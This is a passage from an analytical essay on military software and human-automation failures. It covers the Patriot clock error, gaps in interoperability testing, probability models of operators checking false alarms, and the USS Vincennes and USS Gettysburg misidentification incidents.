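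GAO's report attributes the failure to the limited precision of a 24-bit computer and does not mention a partly applied update. Skeel does not name the source of his explanation, but GAO's figures support it. GAO multiplies the full clock error by the missile's speed, which is correct only if the error did not cancel, so the software must have been mixing two kinds of clock reading somewhere. Skeel's account of how that happened is probably right. The incomplete change must also have come before the Army's eventual correction, because Israeli recordings had already revealed the shifting gate.

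Those recordings reached the Patriot project office on 11 February. They showed a shift of 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so officials could easily have extrapolated the 20-hour limit, but they did not. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

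A restart would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds, while installing new software meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. If the warning had specified a restart every few hours, Alpha Battery would probably have tracked the missile with its old software. The battery might still have missed, since Skeel notes serious doubts about Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all.

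*Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), an online summary of an Aviation Week article, reported that the crew had received notice of the Scud by voice and data but that the system did not display it. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand and the article blamed the missile's unusual speed instead of the clock. Still, a missing symbol would fit GAO's description of how the range gate filters out objects. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, which is how the Army learned of the fault.

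### Why testing leaves combinations out

A network of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs and eleven make 55, because the eleventh could link to each of the other ten. GAO's 1998 report counted about 100 major systems in US theatre air and missile defence, which would make 4,950 pairs.

Real networks have far fewer links. A weather program does not need to exchange data with a missile launcher, and many units join a shared data link or pass messages through a gateway, which translates between message formats. If ten systems all connect to one gateway, they need only ten connections, and an eleventh system adds one. But the eleventh system must still interpret each field as its senders intended, which the gateway does not guarantee. All the systems also depend on the gateway. The US services had fielded about 30 versions of one such gateway, the Air Defense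 System Integrator, and had not tested any of them jointly. Testers knew of five fielded versions of Aegis software, so those two products alone could be paired in about 5 × 30 = 150 ways, not counting differences in settings.

The Joint Interoperability Test Command, which was responsible for certifying interoperability, could test no more than 200 systems a year and usually reviewed about 100. Around 45% of the air and missile defence systems had not been tested or certified. The Test Command could not compel programme managers to submit their systems, and many managers had never heard of the requirement. In a 1996 survey, only 12 of 424 acquisition managers and students at the defence acquisition college knew the interoperability rules.

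A certificate also covers less than it seems to. GAO notes that exercises often link systems by radio, which can lose information that a direct cable would carry. A system may later have to work with equipment that did not exist when it was tested, and commanders may use it in ways the testers did not foresee. The Navy built a test network that feeds the same simulated air battle to real combat systems in laboratories across the country. Even there, an event typically included only four or five systems, or at most ten pairs, according to *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009). Foster and colleagues also found that the committee requesting the tests gave the test team objectives without the requirements behind them, and some of the resulting analysis did not answer the committee's questions.

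### Aegis and the Cooperative Engagement Capability in 1998

The Navy built that test network after a costly failure to combine old and new software. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a network that lets ships and aircraft share unfiltered sensor measurements, whereas an ordinary data link shares finished tracks. Its developers at Johns Hopkins wanted the units of a battle group "to operate as one" (*The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, 1995). Each ship's software has to do more with CEC than with a data link, because it must place the other units' raw measurements correctly in time and space before it can use them. According to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, CEC was introduced to Aegis in Baseline 6.

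The cruisers USS Vicksburg and USS Hue City were the first ships to install CEC. In Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998), GAO analyst Richard Price said the Navy spent $10 million upgrading their computers, but the computers did not work together properly and had only a limited ability to launch weapons. Price blamed the mix of old and new systems, each with its own programs and databases from different vendors. "There's no such thing as plug and play," he said. The Navy kept both cruisers from deploying with a battle group and postponed CEC's operational evaluation from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2000. Price's account is too general to show whether clocks, message formats or something else was at fault.

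Aegis had interoperability problems beyond these two ships. GAO reported in March 1998 that the Test Command had certified only the oldest and most basic of the five Aegis versions it knew of, even though it had seen significant problems with Aegis in several joint exercises. The Aegis programme office replied that the newer versions either had not yet been tested with other Navy systems or were not yet performing well enough in those tests. This was a reasonable objection to joint testing, but it was worrying because the software was already in service.

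The U.S. Navy created an interoperability programme that year in response to what a later budget document called "critical shortfalls". Engineers also began linking the Navy's laboratories to test a whole battle group's systems ashore before installation. The U.S. Naval Institute (1999) reported that eight sites had completed a six-week trial for the USS John F. Kennedy battle group by late February 1999. The trial combined several Aegis versions with two other combat systems, one on the carrier and amphibious ships and an older one on the frigates. Operators called the air picture in a test "the clearest they had ever seen". However, the trial excluded CEC, which the laboratories planned to add for the next battle group, and it simulated the radio links, so its results depended on how accurate the simulation was.

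The laboratories probably caught faults that would otherwise have reached ships at sea, but problems with CEC continued. In 2008, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, a Pentagon test report, rated the ship version effective but listed deficiencies in tracking and engagement that would remain until a better track correlation system was ready. The fiscal 2016 *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reported that some messages did not reach every unit under certain conditions, leaving ships with inconsistent pictures that could affect their fire control. The same tests also showed integration problems when a ship with an older Aegis version supported another ship. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 edition reported no operational test on Aegis ships that year, with the Navy expected to complete one in fiscal 2026.

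### Digital messages in close air support

Close air support means air attacks on enemies who are near friendly troops. A controller on the ground tells the pilot where the target and the friendly troops are, traditionally by voice radio. Digital messages can be faster and reduce copying mistakes. The US services once planned a single system to carry these messages, but they dropped the plan because their requirements differed, and agreed to build separate systems that use a common message standard.

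GAO's *Close Air Support* (2021) found that this had only partly worked. For example, an Air Force F-15E receives digital messages only over Link 16, while a Marine controller's equipment uses a different family of messages. The two can exchange data only through a gateway, and translating between formats sometimes loses part of a message. If the controller sent a complete message and the pilot received one that looks complete, neither has an obvious reason to repeat the details by voice.

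The services had identified 15 technical changes to close such gaps and approved ten of them, seven as early as 2012 and 2013. In September 2020 officials told GAO that none of the ten was in place across all US aircraft and controllers' equipment. The delay was somewhat less serious than it sounds, because a joint committee had decided that two of the changes were enough for basic digital operations, and another concerned still images, which video had largely replaced. However, joint test events had formally assessed only the two basic changes, and officials could not guarantee that a system that passed would still comply after its next update. The events also had not tested the equipment under communications jamming.

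GAO also investigated a new function that Air Force Central Command, which runs US air operations in the Middle East, installed in October 2019. A pilot could ask which friendly units were near a target, and the system would show them on the cockpit display for 45 seconds. It would also send a text message with the number of units, even if it was zero. Soon after installation, the system stopped sending the positions of ground units to aircraft. Engineers found that someone had set it to discard any ground position more than one second old, when the usual limit was 600 seconds. Few units report their position every second, so the filter removed them all.

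With the longer limit, a correctly configured display can still show troops well away from where they are, because a soldier walking at 1.4 m/s covers 840 m in 600 seconds. A pilot can allow for that movement if the display gives the age of each position, but not for troops the display omits.

The system also left old aircraft symbols on the display and sent several text messages where it should have sent one. Engineers could not reproduce either fault. The command's staff dealt with the symbols by switching Link 16 off and on again, and with the extra messages by turning off the text function. Turning off the text function also removed the only message designed to tell a pilot explicitly that no friendly units were nearby. The staff present at installation had received some initial training, but their replacements had none.

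Engineers from the Defense Information Systems Agency helped the command correct the problems and gave some more training in July 2020. The Defense Department accepted GAO's 11 recommendations, which included an updated plan for the technical changes and training for users of the new function. Officials had told GAO that aircraft software can change on a seven-year cycle, so some aircraft could still be waiting for changes the department agreed to make in 2021.

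## How likely a human check is to stop a machine error

A wrong label does no harm if an operator catches it before anyone fires. The chance of catching it depends on how many wrong labels the software produces, how often the operator checks them, and how good the operator's evidence is. A small probability model can combine these and show what happens when over-reliance and bad data exchange occur together. The ratio of aircraft to missiles used below comes from the 2003 Iraq war. The other inputs are illustrative unless the text names a source.

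### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

In 30 days of that war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put this at 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. Suppose that identification software detects 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 0.1% of friendly aircraft as missiles. For every missile and 4,000 aircraft, it produces:

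- True alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- False alarms: 4,000 × 0.001 = 4
- Share of alarms that are true: 0.99 / (0.99 + 4) ≈ 0.198, or about 20%

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from an observation to its probable cause. The theorem also has a form that is easier to reuse, which multiplies the odds before the alarm by how much likelier a missile is than an aircraft to set it off:

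(1 / 4,000) × (0.99 / 0.001) = 990 / 4,000, or about 1 to 4

Half the alarms would be true if the software wrongly flagged only about one aircraft in 4,000. Even without that improvement, 99% of alarms would be true in a heavy attack with ten aircraft for each missile. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the software, an approach meant for heavy missile attacks. Such trust makes sense when 99% of alarms are true, but not when only 20% are.

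The 0.1% false-alarm rate in this example is probably too high for the real Patriot. It would produce 41 false alarms in 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries fired on allied aircraft in two incidents, so crews would have had to stop the other 39. But about 60 batteries were monitoring the airspace, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare fault could lead to a shoot-down.

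People find it difficult to work out from a detector's accuracy how often its alarms are true. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that is right 95% of the time, whether or not a bag contains a threat. If 1% of bags contain one, only 16% of alarms are true. In their experiment, 60 people steered simulated drones while searching photographs for threats with an imperfect detector. Those who learned how often an alarm or a silence was correct relied on the detector more appropriately, and scored higher, than those who learned what share of threats and non-threats it identified correctly. A crew would therefore probably find "one alarm in five is real" more useful than "99% detection", although someone would have to revise the figure whenever the traffic changed.

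### Adding the operator

Let *a* be the share of alarms that the operator accepts unchecked, and *d* the chance that a check catches a false alarm. A false alarm passes if the operator does not check it, or checks it and misses the error:

P(pass) = a + (1 − a)(1 − d)

The table gives the result for illustrative values of *a* and *d*.

| | Sound data (d = 0.9) | Bad shared data (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
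| Operator checks every alarm (a = 0) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Operator accepts 80% unchecked (a = 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The operator catches a share *d*(1 − *a*) of false alarms, where *a* is the chance that the operator accepts an alarm without checking it and *d* is the chance that a check exposes a false alarm. Over-reliance raises *a*. An interoperability failure lowers *d* because it can corrupt the evidence the operator consults. Because these effects multiply, the share caught falls from 90% to 18% with over-reliance alone, to 30% with an interoperability failure alone, and to 6% with both.

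If a crew has both problems, correcting the data alone lowers the pass rate from 0.94 to 0.82, and only training the crew to check every alarm lowers it to 0.70. Doing both lowers it to 0.10. A trial of either remedy by itself could therefore persuade a programme manager that it was hardly worth the money.

The two failures can also cause each other. If a fault corrupts both the label and the evidence against it, a check will seem to confirm the label. Operators who repeatedly get that result have less reason to keep checking, so *a* rises. A high *a* can also lower *d*, because people who rarely check lose practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, illustrate this with a model of an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker. In the model, an organisation with a highly informative checker catches 99.3% of errors but stops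 maintaining its staff's skills, and it catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, it catches 86.8% in normal operation and 75.0% at the first failure.

It is difficult to measure *a* and *d* separately because most experiments record only whether people followed wrong advice. West Point cadets, for example, did so in about 8% of the trials where the advice was wrong. In Skitka's flight simulation, students followed 65% of wrong instructions, although the gauges were always right. If every student who looked at the gauges would have caught the error, then *a* was 0.65. But some may have looked and believed the aid anyway. That strong form of automation bias lowers *d*, so over-reliance affects both *a* and *d*.

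Since 1983, nuclear safety engineers have used an equation of the same form in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) to estimate how likely an operator is to fail at one task after failing at the task before it. They still have little evidence for the values of *a*, which in THERP is the degree of dependence between the two tasks. The standard values between no dependence and complete dependence are 5%, 14.3% and 50%. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, nobody documented a technical basis for them. Their own first estimates, from students operating a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two cases of failure at both tasks.

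### Checking against the same faulty data

A *d* of 0.3 does not require a careless operator. Suppose a check catches 90% of false alarms when the evidence is sound, and none when the fault that produced the label has also corrupted the evidence. If *s* is the share of false alarms with such a shared fault, then:

d = 0.9 × (1 − s)

With *s* at two thirds, *d* is 0.3, so one operator would miss 70% of false alarms. Adding a second operator who looks at the same picture would hardly help, because both would miss all the false alarms with a shared fault and 1% of the rest, which comes to 67%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 49% (0.7 × 0.7). A lookout with binoculars, or a radar that does not use the shared network, would help more than a second operator.

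A person and a machine can also err on the same case without sharing a fault, because some cases are hard for both. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a person reading X-rays for cancer with software help. In its illustrative figures, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. When the software has missed a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones.

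The reader overlooks 46% of the software's misses, because the difficult tenth of cases accounts for about 39% of them. If the misses were spread evenly over all the cases, the reader would overlook 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 90% = 25%. Similarly, an air-defence exercise that planted false labels on tracks at random could make the crew's checking look more effective than it is, because false labels in real operations probably cluster on tracks that also confuse people.

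Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found this kind of clustering in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They paired each AI answer with the answer of a person who had not seen it, and used a second unaided person's answer to settle disagreements. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If human and machine errors were independent, those percentages would be about equal. People therefore tend to make some of the same mistakes as a machine even when they never see its answer. None of the tasks involved air defence, but 47% is far below the 90% that this model assumes for a good check.

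### When firing on a doubtful alarm is rational

A crew can have good reason to fire on an alarm that is probably false. Let *p* be the chance that the target is hostile, *M* the cost of a missed attack and *W* the cost of a wrong engagement. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so firing is the better choice when:

p > W / (W + M)

If *p* is 20%, firing is better whenever a missed attack would do more than four times as much harm as a wrong engagement. To illustrate with deaths alone, the Scud that hit the Dhahran barracks killed 28 people, and a wrong engagement might kill an aircraft's crew of two. Firing is then better whenever *p* is above 2 / (2 + 28), or 6.7%. A crew that fired at 20% would be following this rule correctly but would still be wrong four times in five. An investigator who saw only the wreckage of a friendly aircraft might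 mistake that policy for automation bias.

However, most missiles do not hit a full barracks, and shooting down an ally's aircraft does harm beyond the deaths. A lower *M* or a higher *W* raises the threshold. The rule also compares firing now with never firing, but a crew may have time to get better evidence first.

How much a check helps depends on *d*. Suppose the operator checks every alarm and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, a risk the earlier formula leaves out. Out of 100 alarms, 20 are true and 80 are false.

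| Result of the check | Sound data (d = 0.9) | Bad shared data (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms the alarm | 18 true, 8 false (69% true) | 18 true, 56 false (24% true) |
| Operator rejects the alarm | 2 true, 72 false (2.7% true) | 2 true, 24 false (7.7% true) |

If the data is sound, a crew with a threshold of 6.7% should fire only on the alarms that the operator confirms. If the data is bad, the crew should also fire on the alarms that the operator rejects, because 7.7% of those are real attacks. The operator's check then cannot change the decision. Better data would allow it to, but an order to check more carefully would not.

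*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control room in the same position. The operator does best to comply with every alert, even one that seems false, and the paper's measure of the operator's own contribution is zero. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, conclude that putting a person in the loop does not ensure that the person contributes meaningfully. In their laboratory experiments, though, people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system. A crew might therefore hold fire when the rule favours firing.

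### Comparison with research on alarms

Researchers usually use signal detection theory to study how a person works with an alarm. The theory describes how a detector separates a signal from noise and how much evidence it needs before it responds. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a rule for the best threshold that matches the engagement rule above. If there are 4,000 aircraft per missile and a missed attack is 14 times as bad as a wrong engagement, a missile must be at least 4,000 / 14 ≈ 286 times as likely as an aircraft to produce the evidence. The alarm in this example exceeds that threshold, because a missile is 990 times as likely as an aircraft to set it off.

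Their results also show how little a second detector may add. They measure sensitivity as the distance between the average signal and the average noise, in standard deviations. If a person and a yes-or-no aid each have a sensitivity of 1, their best combined sensitivity is about 1.3. If the aid has a sensitivity of 2 and the person has 1, the best is about 2.06, barely more than the aid alone. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the person and the aid have uncorrelated information and the person gives the aid exactly the right weight.

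Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, allowed for correlation by treating the operator and the alarm as "partially correlated noisy channels". They found that designers usually choose the threshold that works best for the alarm alone, which does not give the best results once an operator is involved. The simple formula cannot show this because it treats *a* and *d* as fixed whatever the software's false-alarm rate.

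In practice, *a* should fall as false alarms increase. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, by Wickens and Colcombe, found in experiments that student pilots complied less with a warning system that was more prone to false alerts. A crew that heard daily alarms, four fifths of them false, would probably stop accepting 80% of them unchecked. But crews need enough alarms to learn from, and the illustrative rates give only about 50 for the whole 2003 campaign, an average of less than one for each of the 60 batteries.

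People do not always learn to ignore bad warnings, even with practice. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that students kept responding throughout an experiment to warnings that carried no information. These warnings were particularly hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging, much as a console attaches an identity label to a track.

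Meyer also suggested that complying with an alarm is different from relying on the absence of one. The formula covers only compliance, so it does not account for omission errors. In this example, the software misses one missile in 100. For every 100 missiles that arrive, about 400,000 friendly aircraft also pass without an alarm, and an operator would have to find the missed missile among them.

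## Warships that misidentified aircraft: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The probability model assumes that the software produces a wrong label and the operator has a chance to catch it. Roughly the reverse happened on the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, when the ship's Aegis system recorded an airliner climbing after take-off but the crew reported a fighter diving towards them. The model better fits the case of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which fired at two US Navy jets in December 2024. Its crew mistook the jets for missiles while the equipment that should have identified the jets was faulty.

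### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

At 10:13 local time on 3 July 1988, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led almost straight towards the ship. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

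| Local time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The aircraft already has the label "unknown–assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports an IFF reply typical of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its superiors that it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out "possible" commercial aircraft |
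| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | Soon after this point, the captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board died. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. During that time one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the gunboats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Rogers followed the gunboats on his own display and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

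The report of an F-14 came from an IFF query aimed at the wrong place. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF panel accepted replies only from a set area that did not move with the selected track. At 300 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds, so the panel was still querying the airfield after the airliner had left. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II reply, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

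Aegis also attached IFF replies to tracks automatically, and it never recorded a Mode II reply for this aircraft. The supervisor therefore had access to IFF readings tied to the aircraft as well as readings tied to a patch of ground. When another operator repeated the query, he received only the Mode III code. By then several people had heard "F-14" over the internal voice circuits, and somebody had attached that label to the track on the large display.

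The crew had other reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. Those figures made it look very unlikely that a challenged aircraft would be civilian, but they excluded airliners that ships had recognised without a challenge. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single regional control centre in one week that July.

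The crew also read too much into the aircraft's position and silence. The aircraft was about 3.4 miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway, and Rogers was used to airliners that kept to the centreline. It did not answer the ship's warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

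### Whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. Fogarty's findings do not support a later, stronger claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote when he endorsed the findings that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. An operator, not Aegis, gave it the identity "unknown–assumed enemy".

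The Aegis system on the Vincennes had the aircraft's correct course, speed and altitude, and a Mode III code, all consistent with an airliner. These data did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. Aegis gave the crew no correct recommendation to reject, so the case is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

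Still, Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data, which was correct. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, and one of its operators took it for a pilgrimage flight. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. He did not need to decide that it was civilian, because he also considered how far it would pass from his ship and what an F-14 could do to a ship. His decision was easier than Rogers's, because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes.

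### Why the crew reported a descent

Most of the reports of falling altitude came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed information to the commanders over an internal voice circuit. He testified that he reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. Three others supported him. After the engagement, the Vincennes crew told their superiors that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. According to the tapes, it had been climbing through 13,000 feet at about 383 knots.

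Fogarty asked two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, to help explain the difference. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new evidence to fit it. By the end the coordinator was reportedly yelling. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

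Stress and expectation explain well why nobody corrected the coordinator, but they explain his mistake less well, because a frightened operator could misread the speed or course as easily as the altitude.

The display's design makes this mistake easier to understand. The large screens in front of the commanders could show a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number among about a dozen other items on a small readout. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember the previous number. Crowe recommended a large display that would show "ascending" or "descending". *Machine Failing* traces the software's part in the accident to how the Navy acquired it, long before the ship reached the Gulf.

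Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or that he read out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes. The recorded numbers fit this suggestion well. When the aircraft was 12 miles away it was at 12,370 feet, so the range in miles nearly matched the altitude in thousands of feet. The range then fell to 11, 10 and nine while the altitude kept rising. Anyone who mistook range for altitude would have reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, gave exactly that rate when he described the coordinator's reports. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet until it was 11 miles away and at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

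That does not explain why some crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that the aircraft passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. At least one operator probably remembered that reading as earlier than it was.

### The track number that moved to another aircraft

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed and that the crew had confused two aircraft. Her reconstruction has five steps:

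1. The Vincennes and the Sides detected the airliner almost simultaneously. The Vincennes numbered the track 4474, while the Sides reported it over the data link as 4130 and then, after briefly losing the link, as 4131.
2. Aegis worked out that both tracks were the same aircraft and kept the number 4131. It did not alert the operators to the change.
3. The number 4474 was now free. The destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, gave it to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending and gaining speed.
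4. The British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and passed the Spruance's track to the Vincennes.
5. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Most of this sequence comes from Dotterway's interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that put less blame on his crew. One entry on the tapes supports that explanation. At 10:22 a fire-control console on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds and showed an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The track number was therefore in use again for a different aircraft, and somebody on the Vincennes had looked at that track.

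Fogarty had concluded that no "track crossover" occurred, but he was considering whether the number 4131 ever referred to two aircraft at once. Dotterway's argument concerns 4474, which referred to two aircraft one after the other, so the two accounts conflict less than they appear to.

The timing is a more serious problem. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after it was selected on the console, by about 10:23:45 at the latest. According to Crowe, the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until 10:23:45, and the reports of a descent came in the 20 to 30 seconds before his decision to fire. The coordinator could not have been reading the A-6's altitude if its track had already disappeared. Anyone who read the full entry for 4474 would also have seen a range of 110 miles instead of 20.

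Dotterway believed that eight crew members had probably been reading the A-6's data. As evidence, she compared 18 altitudes that crew members remembered with the recordings and found that those that differed most traced a steady descent. But most of them came from the last two minutes and were far too low for a climbing aircraft, so they would look like a descent whatever had caused the errors.

The change of number may still have started the idea that the aircraft was descending. One operator testified that he had reported a falling altitude when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away, at about the time the A-6 appeared under the old number. The coordinator, who already believed that an F-14 was attacking, seems more likely to have confused range with altitude in his later reports. Neither mistake would have lasted long if the commanders had been able to see the altitude rising on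 the large screen.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the matter, since Rogers still had an unidentified aircraft closing on him and ignoring his warnings. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had held fire at 20 miles and fired within half a minute of hearing about the descent, which supports Crist's view. But the aircraft would also soon have been too close for his missiles, so he might have fired then anyway.

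### Two jets on their way back to the carrier

The Gettysburg commanded air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On 21 December 2024, about a week after entering the Red Sea, the group launched its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. Fabey describes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* how the group then spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and attack drones.

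USS Gettysburg had little recent practice with the ships and aircraft around it. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it three days earlier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It took no part in planning the strikes.

A crew normally has several ways to recognise a friendly jet. The jet sends an encrypted IFF reply (Mode 5) and regularly reports its position and identity over Link 16. The sensor-sharing network CEC adds other units' radar measurements. On the Gettysburg, these sources had been failing for weeks. Investigators found that Link 16 was "noticeably degraded". Crew members described old IFF replies that stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and IFF that did not correlate with CEC. With a correlation fault, a ship can receive a valid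 friendly reply and still show the jet as unknown, because the software has not attached the reply to the jet's track.

Marine Corps Times reports that the strikes that evening began at about 5 p.m. GMT (8 p.m. local time), and that Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. GMT. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors with his concerns.

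While the jets were returning to the carrier, a new team took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. Its members did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The cruiser was also recovering its own helicopter, which required it to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but at least three Super Hornets were still in the air.

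Two Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's displays as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the Gettysburg fired one missile at each. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Both survived. The pilot of the second jet switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The Gettysburg also tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

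At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that the group had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the group's battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, gave no order to cease fire.

### How an unreported fault changes what "unknown" means

How much a missing IFF reply counts against a contact depends on how often the equipment fails. Suppose, for illustration, that five friendly jets approach the carrier for every missile, and that missiles never send a friendly reply. If the IFF system fails to show a reply from 2% of friendly jets, the odds that a contact without a reply is a missile are:

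1 / (5 × 0.02) = 10 to 1, or 91%

If faults hide the replies of 40% of friendly jets, the odds become:

1 / (5 × 0.4) = 1 to 2, or 33%

The operator sees the same symbol in both cases. Nobody had told the Gettysburg's new team about the faults, so they had no reason to use the lower figure. They also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, which made a missile seem even more likely. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

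The investigators nevertheless judged that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They also concluded that Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's proficiency. That seems fair about the equipment, since several people on his ship knew that IFF often failed. It is less clear how much he could have learned in the last minutes, when his team had lost track of the situation.

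U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the press release that accompanied the findings, attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group, and does not mention the equipment. Yet the investigation listed the IFF and Link 16 problems among its grounds for faulting the decision to fire, and a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

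### What the cruiser's modernisation contributed

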